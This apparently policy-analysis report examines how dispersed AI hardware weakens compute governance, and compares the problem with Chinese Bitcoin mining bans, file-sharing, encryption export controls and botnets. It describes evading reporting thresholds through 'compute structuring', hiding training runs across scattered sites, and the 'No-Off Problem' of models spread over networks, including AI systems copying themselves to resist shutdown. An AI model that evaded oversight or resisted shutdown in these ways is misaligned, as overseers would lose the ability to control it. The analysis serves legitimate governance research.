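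Chips also have much shorter lives than power lines, which can last for decades. Large cloud companies typically write off servers over five or six years. If the computing power of chips sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2024, about 60 per cent of all the AI computing power ever sold is less than a year old (1 − 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6). So if buyers put their new chips in new places, most of the world's AI compute could be in those places within two years, without anyone moving an old chip. Factories switched from steam to electricity more slowly, partly because their steam engines kept working.

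The chips' short lives also make scattered hardware more expensive to maintain. A company with one large building can replace its chips a hall at a time, while SPAN would have to send technicians to thousands of houses. This cost matters less for phones and personal computers, which their owners replace anyway.

Distance also matters less for AI compute than for electricity. A 200-token answer takes up about a kilobyte, which costs almost nothing to send across an ocean. Early electricity companies had to build close to their customers, and losses in the wires still limit how far power can travel economically. An AI company can build wherever electricity and land are available and serve users almost anywhere.

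As a result, AI companies can benefit from more diversity of demand than Insull could. A data centre in Virginia can serve European offices from three in the morning, local time, and Californian ones until eight in the evening. It can use some of the remaining hours for training, which doesn't have to happen at a particular time. Batching saves more. All this favours large shared sites, but cheap data transmission helps small ones too, because a cabinet outside a house in Nevada can serve a customer in New York.

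### What would move AI production

Use spread widely in all three cases, but production moved in different directions. Widespread use of AI is therefore poor evidence that its chips will spread out. Computing can also spread out and concentrate at the same time, as when phones run small models and data centres run large ones.

Cost explains most of these shifts. Turbines made larger power stations more economical, microprocessors did the same for desktop computers, and fast connections later did so for data centres. None of these changes made the next one inevitable, and a forecast based on any single period would have missed the reversal that followed. The outcome also depended on who was paying. Rooftop solar grew because it could save homeowners money, even though large solar farms produced electricity at a lower cost.

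The personal computer is the best precedent for AI computation moving into homes and offices. It succeeded because small computers became cheap enough to leave idle and good enough for most people's work. Many phones already meet both conditions for simple AI requests, but the best AI models need hardware that few people could afford to leave idle.

Better chips and smaller models will make today's AI abilities cheaper to run at home, but developers will also use these improvements to offer more in data centres. Where people run AI will depend on whether they stop needing the improvements. Word processing reached that point early, because a faster computer didn't make a letter much better. Drafting an email with AI might reach it soon. But a company competing to discover drugs or write software may keep paying for the best system, and for thousands of copies of it.

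Limits on large sites, such as the long wait for a grid connection that helped motivate SPAN's plan, could also move production away from them. That pressure will weaken if utilities build connections faster, but if local opposition or power shortages get worse, companies might accept higher running costs to open sooner.

The choice of examples also affects the conclusion. Electricity and cloud computing suggest that shared production replaces private production, but households once bought ice from central factories and now make it in their own refrigerators. Commercial laundries lost much of their work to home washing machines, most of which run only a few hours a week. Ice and laundry are weaker precedents for AI than the personal computer, though, because they are expensive to transport and the text of an AI's answer is not. The personal computer replaced time-sharing, which also delivered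 its results over a wire.

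## What do AI rules lose if the hardware cannot be found?

Governments use compute to decide which AI models need extra rules, and sometimes to control who can build them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the fullest case for this approach, known as compute governance. They compared compute with the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, and concluded that compute is the easiest to govern. They gave four reasons:

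- **Detectability:** Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which need a lot of power and cooling. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling.
- **Excludability:** Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, because copies cost almost nothing.
- **Quantifiability:** Officials can count chips and look up how fast each one runs.
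- **Concentrated supply chain:** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

### What dispersal changes

Detectability declines most when hardware spreads out. Sastry and colleagues warned that decentralised training might undermine it, and noted that finding a data centre doesn't reveal which models are inside.

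Excludability, the ability to deny people access to chips, remains but becomes harder to use. A cloud company can cut a customer off from 10,000 chips with one instruction, but if 10,000 people own one chip each, an authority has to persuade or compel each of them.

A chip's speed is as easy to measure in a living room as in a data centre. The total computation used in a training run is harder to work out, because the records may be split among many owners.

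The supply chain stays concentrated, because even scattered chips come from the same few factories. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development.

Rapid growth in chip sales makes this property more useful. If sales keep growing at the current rate, a government that starts recording them today would, within two years, have records of 84 per cent of all the AI computing power ever sold. But those records would show only the first buyer, and the chips sold before recording began would still exist.

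### Thresholds in current law

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. These are the main examples:

| Rule | Training compute | Who has duties | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | Providers of general-purpose models | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | In force |
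| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Large frontier developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 operations | Companies developing the models | Revoked in January 2025 |

Compute is only a rough guide to danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, recommends using a threshold as a filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely.

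The EU has a similar rule. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider can contest this with evidence about what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

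According to AGORA's copy of California SB 53 (2025), the law requires any developer of a model above the threshold to publish basic information when it releases the model and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

Both laws count the compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are. A company that trains a model in fifty buildings has the same duties as one that uses a single building, and it normally knows how much compute it used in total. The laws therefore work on scattered hardware as long as the developer reports honestly. An authority needs to find the hardware only when a developer hides a training run or lies about its size.

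Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, had a second threshold that did depend on location. Owners had to report a computing cluster only if it was capable of 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s, and its machines were in one data centre with very fast links between them. SPAN's planned 80,000 cabinets would have several times that capacity, but they wouldn't have counted because they would be at separate houses.

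### Detecting a training run

If a training run is not reported, an authority has to detect it some other way, and large power demand is one of the clearest signs. The table shows how much hardware a 100-day run would need if each H100 ran at 40 per cent of its top speed. It uses the ratio of power to chips at Colossus 1 and Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, and leaves out the extra compute that scattered training may need.

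| Size of run | H100s | Total power | Power per site if split among 100 sites | Approximate cost of hardware and sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 2,900 | 4 MW | 0.04 MW | $150 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (California threshold) | 29,000 | 40 MW | 0.4 MW | $1.5 billion |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (estimate for Grok 4) | 145,000 | 200 MW | 2 MW | $7.5 billion |

A training run at the EU threshold would already be easy to miss, even with all the chips in one place. For example, the imaginary warehouse with 5,000 smuggled chips and a textile firm's electricity contract could finish one in about two months. This is mainly because chips have become faster, so a run that counted as large in 2023 now fits in an ordinary industrial building.

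Spreading out the hardware does more to hide larger training runs. A 200-megawatt data centre is hard to miss, but 100 sites of 2 megawatts each could pass for small factories. The equipment would still cost billions of dollars, so purchase records might reveal more than satellite images.

### Adding up divided work

A developer can also rent its hardware from several cloud companies. Suppose it trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and buys a quarter of the work from each of four providers. The model is above California's threshold, but each provider sees only 3 × 10^25 operations. If the law required providers to report customers above 10^26, none of the four would have to report this developer.

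Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring". The name comes from banking, where structuring means dividing a large cash deposit into smaller ones to avoid a reporting rule. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo make compute structuring more practical. Kryś and colleagues don't claim to know how likely anyone is to try it.

Each provider in this example would still have a very large customer. Its share of the work would take about 21 million H100-hours and cost $42 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. A provider would normally want to know who was paying a bill that large. If the developer used forty providers, each bill would be about $4 million and would attract less attention, but the developer would have more contracts to manage.

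In this case, no single provider has all the information, but an authority could recover the total if it could require the providers to share their records. That would be much harder if some providers were abroad or the developer used its own hidden chips for part of the work.

### Finding someone responsible

An AI law also has to apply to someone. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training". In the EU, the provider is the person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. OpenAI and Google easily fit both definitions.

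AI rules are harder to apply to a model like Covenant-72B, which at least 70 contributors helped to train. If they had all done equal shares, each would have performed about 7 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. The whole run used only about a twentieth of the threshold. But in a much larger project of the same kind, the model could cross a threshold even if no contributor came close.

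A regulator could reasonably start with whoever organised the training run. The word "initiated" in SB 53 might cover a start-up that chose the model's design and invited others to contribute. That start-up would probably have less than $500 million in revenue, so it would not have to publish and follow a risk plan, even if its model was as capable as a large company's.

This problem would be worse if a project had no organiser. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes networks in which contributors own shares of a model in proportion to the compute they supply. The model would be split among their machines so that no one could obtain a full copy. A court could still try to hold individual contributors liable, but each might have run a standard program without knowing much about the model. No existing training project has gone this far,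 and the known ones have identifiable founders or companies.

### Deciding which country's law applies

Scattered hardware can put one training run under several legal systems. The American company Prime Intellect, for instance, coordinated GPUs on different continents to train the model INTELLECT-1. A country might claim authority because some of the chips are on its territory, because the company is based there, or because its residents use the finished model.

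The EU relies mainly on where a provider offers its model. A company based outside the EU must follow the AI Act if it offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and it usually has to appoint a representative there. Regulators can therefore decide that the Act applies without knowing where the training took place.

AI rules become harder to enforce. Suppose contributors in Germany, Brazil and Vietnam train a model across their machines and release it for download on an anonymous website. EU officials could demand records from the German contributors, but they would need other governments' help to inspect the machines in Brazil and Vietnam. If only a few of the machines were in Germany, a raid there might not stop the training run.

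The problem is more serious for an international agreement to limit training. Barnett points out that governments would need to convince their rivals that they had no large stocks of undeclared chips, including at military sites. A country could comply and still fail to prove it, especially if its hardware was scattered.

### Stopping a system

A government can usually stop a model on a company's servers by ordering the company to turn it off, but that doesn't work once the model's parameters are public. Barnett notes that the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and that no government could prove it had deleted every copy.

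Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model still doesn't spread its capability on a large scale. Using it heavily takes specialised hardware, most of which is in central clusters and costs more than most people can afford. The gaming card with a 32-billion-parameter model, for example, can hold only six long conversations at once. Running 100,000 agents with similar needs would take about 17,000 of these cards. If the main cloud companies refused to run a dangerous model, people could keep their private copies but would struggle to use them on that scale.

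This argument is less reassuring about harm that needs only one copy of a model. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that designs a new pathogen. The user could share the design widely, so switching off the model afterwards would achieve little. They therefore argue that rules for the use of AI can't replace rules for its development.

A peer-to-peer network could remove the control that a few large cloud companies provide. Its members' machines organise the work among themselves, without a central server. Together they might run a model too large for any one machine, and the model would keep working when some members left.

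Suppose the network divides a model into 20 parts and ten different machines hold each part. The model works as long as at least one copy of every part is online. If an authority shuts down half the machines at random, then:

- Chance that a given part survives = 1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 99.9%
- Chance that all 20 parts survive = 0.999^20 ≈ 98%

Shutting down 90 per cent of the machines would reduce the model's chance of survival to about 1 in 5,000, but the model could still return if someone had a backup of the missing parts. An authority would therefore need to reach almost all the owners at about the same time, whereas with a data centre it may need to reach only one company.

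Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and describes it as the most significant long-term risk of the networks he proposes. He thinks money could make it worse, because owners who earned income from a valuable model would be reluctant to disconnect their machines, and new owners would have a reason to join. A persuasive model might also help recruit new owners.

Long still concludes that decentralisation would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. Today's developers race one another and keep their training methods secret, while a shared network could publish its methods and data and give many people a say. Nobody could remove the model's safeguards in private, because nobody could take a full copy of it. *Position Paper: Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) also claims that decentralisation reduces risk.

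That conclusion seems too strong. The protection against misuse depends on nobody being able to extract the model, and Long left the technical details of such a system to later work. The same feature would leave no single owner able to turn the model off. Publishing the training data could help outsiders find problems, but not necessarily before people came to rely on the model. Long also leads a company that develops this kind of network, and he compares the risks without estimating how large they are.

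So far, decentralised networks for running models are much less capable than data centres. Long cites Petals, a volunteer project that ran a 70-billion-parameter model at up to 6 tokens a second. At that speed, the network is usable for one slow conversation but is a poor way to run thousands of agents.

A system might also become hard to stop if it could copy itself to new machines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on some of the skills this would require. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that success rates on these tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. However, AISI ran the tests in controlled, simplified settings and cautioned that the models would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

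### How urgent is the problem?

The policy writer Dean Ball argued early on that compute thresholds would fail, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually comes to cover small companies. Regulators can raise it to spare them, but developers also learn to do more with less compute, so a higher threshold misses models that would once have counted as powerful. Ball noted that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on some important tests.

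Ball thought decentralised training would add to the problem. If cloud companies had to check only customers whose work exceeded a published limit, anyone who wanted to avoid the check would know how much they could buy from each company. But he didn't know whether training could be split between different companies' data centres or different types of chip, and he thought it unlikely that millions of personal computers would ever train a leading model.

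Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion. The compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication that only about a dozen companies owned data centres that could supply enough compute for a leading model, even across several locations. A government could track those companies' purchases. The article also argued that a secret network of data centres would need large fibre-optic construction projects that would be easy to notice. But it warned that reinforcement learning might weaken these arguments, because machines exchange less data during this kind of training.

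Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to stay ahead. Low-communication methods let developers use compute in more places, but they don't reduce the amount a leading model needs. The largest companies can use the same methods with far more chips. For that reason, Kryś and colleagues think export controls on chips will remain useful.

Later experiments have answered some of Ball's questions. Covenant-72B used hardware from separate contributors, while Google and reportedly Pluralis combined different types of chip. Covenant's contributors also didn't need to lay new cables, which weakens Transformer's point about construction.

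But none of these projects came close to a leading model. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much compute to reach the EU threshold and about 210 times as much to reach California's. If decentralised runs grow fivefold a year, as they did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, they will reach the EU threshold in early 2028 and California's in mid-2029. At Epoch AI's longer-term rate of 20-fold a year, they would reach both during 2027. Growth could fall short of either rate if projects can't find enough hardware.

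Barnett found in 2026 that relatively few large data centres still held the vast majority of AI computing power. This may overstate the concentration, because Epoch AI has located less than half of the world's AI compute. But Heim and Pilz's point about ownership holds, since a few American companies own most of the chips.

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 50 times as much compute as the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At those rates, a developer could produce an equally capable model with 10^25 FLOP one to three and a half years after Grok 4's release. The threshold might already miss such a model, or might not do so until early 2029.

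So far, the evidence supports Transformer and Kryś and colleagues on leading models, because these still need more hardware than anyone is likely to assemble unnoticed. Ball's argument is stronger for models a few years behind, because their compute needs shrink until an ordinary building or a modest network is enough. Sastry and colleagues made a similar distinction between being the most capable developer and reaching a fixed level of ability. A government has more time if it worries mainly about the most capable developer than if it worries about a particular dangerous skill.

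*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that leading training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that regulations should be designed to detect illicit distributed training, with tools that range from chip tracking to whistleblower protection.

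### When the extra compute comes after training

Training thresholds can also fail even when every chip can be found and the developer reports honestly. Many models give better answers when they use more compute per request, for example by reasoning longer or trying a problem many times. This extra inference compute doesn't add to the training total, so a model can become more capable in use without crossing a threshold.

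Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for the size of the effect, measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

- Effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and a user gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute. That adds the equivalent of 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute (0.7 × 4), so the model might perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, but its legal status would stay the same.

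This could happen on a home computer. The 32-billion-parameter model on the gaming card would take about 10^24 FLOP to train on 5 trillion tokens. The card takes about two seconds to produce a short answer, so 10,000 times as much work would take about five and a half hours. That wait might be acceptable for one important question but not for a business with thousands of customers.

In practice, the gain may be much smaller than the formula suggests. It varies between tasks and is largest where a computer can check the answer, as in some mathematics and programming. Ord also warns that many methods plateau, after which more compute makes little difference. He thought a model at GPT-4's level might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase, although OpenAI's o3 had already made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

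Developers also use inference during training, for example when one model writes training data for another. The EU counts the compute used to generate such synthetic data, and SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so the gap is mainly in inference after a model's release. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none set any duty based on inference.

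Adding an inference threshold would be difficult. Regulators can assess a model once for its training compute, but its inference compute depends on what each user does with it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that several organisations can share the work, and that it isn't always clear where one run ends and another begins. If an agent stores its results and another agent uses them a week later, regulators would have to decide whether to count the computation once or twice.

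Ord suggests a lower training threshold for models adapted to benefit from large amounts of inference, but he acknowledges that this would complicate the rules. In the EU, the Commission can already designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, but it first has to know that the model exists and what it can do with extra inference.

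## What happened when governments regulated computing they could not locate?

Governments had to deal with scattered computing long before anyone trained a model over the internet. China banned Bitcoin mining, American courts ruled against music file-sharing services, the United States restricted exports of encryption software, and police in many countries broke up networks of hijacked computers. In each case, the authorities did not know at first where most of the machines or copies were.

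The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that a government rarely has to find every user. It can instead put pressure on internet providers, search engines, banks, payment companies and other intermediaries that have offices, staff or money within its borders.

In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo, an American company, to stop people in France from reaching its auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said it couldn't tell where its visitors were, but experts advised the court that internet addresses would identify about 70 per cent of French users. Yahoo had a French subsidiary that the court could fine, and in early 2001 the company removed such items from all its auctions.

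Goldsmith and Wu also argued that control doesn't have to be perfect. If breaking a rule becomes expensive or awkward enough, most people stop, even though a determined minority can still get round it.

### Bitcoin mining in China

Bitcoin miners run machines that randomly guess answers to a numerical puzzle, and a miner who finds a valid answer earns new bitcoins. The network's hash rate is the number of guesses all the machines make each second, usually given in exahashes (10^18 guesses). Analysts can estimate it from how often miners find valid answers, without knowing where the machines are.

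National shares are harder to estimate. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, estimated them using data from mining pools, services that let miners combine their work and share the rewards. Pools have access to the internet address each miner connects from, which suggests a country.

China's cabinet promised a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining in May 2021. Inner Mongolia banned mining that month, and in June officials in Xinjiang told miners in one industrial hub to shut down, according to Fortune (2021). Later in June, Sichuan cut off electricity to every mine in the province, according to Chinese media reports cited in Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021). In September, a national notice prohibited new mining projects and barred power companies from supplying miners, according to Xinhua's *China to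 tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

The first two figures in this table come from *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021), and the others come from *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022).

| Date | China's recorded share of the hash rate |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
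| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

The zero is almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thought it unlikely that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites within a month. It suggested that many had kept mining through July and August but had used virtual private networks (VPNs) or other proxy services, which made them appear to be in another country. The same data put 3 per cent of the world's mining in Germany and 2 per cent in Ireland, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either.

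But many machines did stop. The total hash rate, which a VPN can't disguise, fell to 57 exahashes a second on 27 June 2021. Fortune (2021) reported a drop of more than half between mid-May and early July. This drop was larger than China's recorded share of the hash rate in April, perhaps because daily estimates fluctuate, or because the Cambridge sample, which covered only about 37 per cent of the network, understated China's share.

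The world's total hash rate had almost recovered by 21 December, when it reached 194 exahashes a second. The American share rose from 17 per cent in April 2021 to 38 per cent in January 2022. China's ban therefore moved a lot of mining abroad without reducing the world's total for long. The ban can't explain all of the decline in China's share, which had already been falling for more than a year.

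The Cambridge map ends in January 2022. Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor, publishes newer estimates, but they aren't directly comparable with Cambridge's because they combine pool data with sales of mining machines and the use of their software. Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share of global hashrate at 14.1 per cent late that year. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, put it at 12.2 per cent, or 115 exahashes a second, which still made China the third-largest mining country.

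Fairly recent machines use about 20 joules per trillion hashes, so 115 exahashes a second takes about 2.3 gigawatts. That is nearly twice the power of the computing equipment in Colossus 2. The country where this mining takes place has prohibited it for five years and repeated the ban in February 2026.

It's unclear how much of this mining is hidden and how much local officials tolerate. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reported that sources in the machine trade repeatedly pointed to Xinjiang, though public data has no regional breakdown. Philpot attributes part of the recent decline to enforcement there, which suggests that officials can find at least some of the machines when they look. Hash rate figures can mislead, though. Venezuela's rose in 2026 under a nationwide ban, apparently because the state itself does most of the mining.

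### How investigators found hidden miners

China's largest cryptocurrency mines were easy targets. By September 2021 Inner Mongolia had closed 45 mining projects that together used 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours a year (CoinDesk, 2021), an average of about 17 megawatts each. The last of the 45 had 10,100 machines in a government-run technology park. Closures then slowed to four in the following months, according to Forkast, either because few large mines remained or because officials were making less effort.

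Smaller miners were harder to notice, but they still had to connect to a pool. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) describes how investigators traced these connections to internet addresses, and from there to accounts with electricity companies. In Jiangsu province they found about 4,500 addresses, a fifth of which belonged to public institutions such as universities and state-owned firms.

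The Jiangsu miners used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 11 megawatts on average. That is about 2.4 kilowatts per address if the figure covers all 4,500 addresses, or about 12 if it covers only the public institutions. Even the higher figure is slightly less than one of SPAN's cabinets would draw. The miners' total use was 0.01 per cent of the province's electricity demand, so nobody would have found them from the provincial total. Investigators used the network connections to identify which accounts to check.

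Electricity records can be enough to find a miner who operates at large scale or steals power. In 2019, before the ban, police in the Jiangsu city of Zhenjiang seized about 4,000 machines after the local power company noticed unusual consumption. The owners had allegedly stolen about 20 million yuan (roughly $3 million) worth of electricity. In Yunnan, some miners avoided the grid's fees by buying power directly from generators, and in 2021 the province responded by requiring them to connect to the grid. Fortune noted that this requirement would make it easier to cut them off later.

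Chinese officials relied heavily on intermediaries, as Goldsmith and Wu would have expected. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's notice *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022) required the city's data-centre operators to check their own sites and customers for cryptocurrency mining and to sign a pledge not to take part. An operator that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on its public credit record. Officials could therefore leave much of the searching to companies that already had access to the machines.

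### Music file-sharing

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs stayed on users' machines, but Napster's servers held the index of who had which song. Record companies sued, and in February 2001 an American appeals court held that Napster could be liable because it knew about the copying and could block it. A court order followed in March, and Napster went offline in July. Without the index, tens of millions of users could no longer find one another's files.

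Later systems such as Gnutella had no central index to close, because each search passed from one user's computer to the next. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that companies could be liable if they encouraged users to break copyright, and Grokster shut down that year. A court order shut down LimeWire, a popular Gnutella program, in October 2010. Surveys by the research firm NPD found that the share of American internet users who downloaded music from such networks fell from 16 per cent in late 2007 to 9 per cent in late 2010. So removing a popular program reduced use, even though the network had no centre.

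From September 2003 the record companies also sued or threatened to sue more than 30,000 American users, whom they identified by asking internet providers for the names behind internet addresses. In surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29 per cent in spring 2003 to 14 per cent at the end of that year.

That fall may partly reflect people's reluctance to admit to something that could get them sued. *Is P2P Dying or Just Hiding?* (Karagiannis et al., 2004) measured traffic on a major internet link and found no decline in file-sharing. Much of the traffic had moved away from its usual ports, the numbered channels that network operators use to tell one kind of traffic from another. As with the Chinese miners, enforcement made the activity harder to measure just when people most wanted to know what effect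 enforcement was having.

A Swedish law that took effect in April 2009 gives a cleaner test. It let copyright holders ask a court to order an internet provider to identify a suspected file-sharer. *Piracy and Music Sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had made no such change, and found that Swedish internet traffic fell by 16 per cent and music sales rose by 36 per cent in the first six months. The effects then almost disappeared, probably because few people had been caught.

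Norway had a more lasting decline without a comparable law. The survey company Ipsos estimated that Norwegians illegally copied 1.2 billion songs in 2008 and 210 million in 2012, a fall of more than 80 per cent. Spotify launched there in late 2008, and streaming soon made up much of the country's music market. The timing alone doesn't prove that streaming caused the fall, but Aguiar and Waldfogel found in a 2018 study of several countries that Spotify displaced both illegal copying and paid downloads.

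### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally needed a licence to export software with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values (2^40). In 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, broke a 40-bit message in three and a half hours by trying keys on about 250 workstations. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many possible values, far too many for any such search.

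Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. Copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated whether Zimmermann had illegally exported it, but closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people around the world were using PGP, and convicting him wouldn't have removed their copies.

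The rules also restricted software but exempted printed books, so in 1997 PGP's supporters legally exported the source code of a new version as a set of books. More than 70 volunteers in Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning the pages and turning them back into working software. Developers in other countries were also making their own encryption products. Hoffman and colleagues (1999) counted 805 from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

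In January 2000 the US government let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most customers after a single technical review. Publishers of freely available source code only had to notify the government. The spread of copies was one of several pressures for this change. American software companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign rivals under the old rules, and in 1999 an appeals court had found that source code could count as protected speech.

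The controls did affect companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered 128-bit encryption to Americans and a weaker 40-bit version to most people abroad. Most users accepted whatever came with their browser, so the rules kept many people from using strong encryption for several years, even though anyone who looked could find it. The rules also left security weaknesses behind. In 2015, researchers found that more than a third of secure websites with trusted certificates still accepted the weak keys designed for export.

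### Botnets

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. One botnet, Gameover Zeus, stole bank details and infected between 500,000 and a million computers. The FBI blamed it for losses of more than $100 million.

The botnet was hard to shut down because each infected computer received its instructions through other infected computers. If a computer lost contact with the others, it tried a changing list of about 1,000 domain names a week, and the criminals could register any of them to regain control.

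In May 2014 police and security companies in more than ten countries attacked both systems at once. They sent the infected computers false contact lists that directed them to a server the authorities controlled. US court orders required domain registries to redirect the backup names, and internet providers to block those the registries couldn't redirect.

By July, according to the US Department of Justice, all or nearly all the active machines were contacting only the substitute server. Cleaning them took longer. The number of infected computers had fallen by 31 per cent, which would have left 345,000 to 690,000 still infected but out of the criminals' reach. A rebuilt version appeared about six weeks after the operation, but researchers found only thousands of infections. The alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, remained free in Russia.

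Other botnets, such as Emotet, recovered better. In January 2021 police took over several hundred servers that controlled Emotet, which had infected about 1.6 million computers, and later used them to remove the malware. New infections appeared that November. Central servers made Emotet easy to interrupt, but as long as most of its operators were free, they could build new ones.

Botnets are a poor guide to volunteer networks because the owners of the infected computers were victims and had good reason to accept help from their internet provider. Someone who earns money from a machine, as a Bitcoin miner does, has a reason to keep it running and hide it.

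### What decided the results

| Case | Central component | Physical trace | Intermediaries within reach | Lawful substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining in China | None in the network, but most miners used pools | Machines and high power use | Power companies, data centres | Mining abroad |
| Napster | Index of songs | Very little | Napster itself | Few licensed downloads |
| Later file-sharing | None in some networks | Very little | Software companies, internet providers | Licensed downloads, then streaming |
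| Encryption software | None | None once copied | Software companies | Weaker export versions |
| Gameover Zeus | Backup domain names | Very little | Domain registries, internet providers | Not relevant to victims |

A central component mainly let the authorities act faster. Napster's users lost their service within months of the court order, while the later networks lasted for years. But Emotet returned after its takedown even though it had a central component, and the Gameover Zeus operation succeeded against a network designed to work without one.

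Intermediaries mattered in every case, which is good evidence for Goldsmith and Wu's argument. Officials did best when the intermediary could see the activity and stop it directly, as a power company can with a large cryptocurrency mine. They did worse when the intermediary could only identify people one at a time. An internet provider could name a suspected file-sharer, but record companies then had to pursue each of the millions of file-sharers separately.

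The encryption case shows the limit of their argument. The US government controlled the companies that sold software, and for a time this determined what most people used. But once a program was public, people could pass it on without those companies. The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption for several years but probably never had much chance of keeping it from capable opponents, so whether they failed depends on what the government wanted.

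A lawful substitute seems to have made the effect last, at least for music. Streaming gave listeners most of what they had wanted from file-sharing, so they had little reason to return to it. Chinese miners could also continue legally, but only by leaving the country, as much of the industry did. Five episodes are too few to show how much each factor matters, particularly since several factors changed at once. For example, Apple opened its iTunes music store in the United States less than five months before the record companies began suing users there.

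### Which case does AI resemble?

As with PGP, no court can recall the copies of a published model. But governments can search for the chips needed to run it on a large scale the same way they searched for mining machines, because someone has to buy, house and power them.

AI chips may be harder to run in secret than mining machines. Frances reports in *Bitcoin News Today* that, according to the investment firm CoinShares, mining infrastructure costs $700,000 to $1 million per megawatt and AI infrastructure costs $8 million to $15 million. A miner can put cheap equipment beside a remote power station and switch it off whenever electricity is short. AI services usually need to run almost continuously. Google's experiments with training that continues when some groups of chips fail suggest that training might tolerate more interruptions.

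In other ways AI chips would be easier to hide. The miners in Jiangsu revealed themselves by connecting to mining pools, which they had to do to get paid. A computer running an open-weight model for its owner doesn't have to connect to any outside service. Training a model across scattered machines does require them to exchange data regularly, in far larger messages than a miner sends, but the traffic may be encrypted and doesn't have to go to a well-known service.

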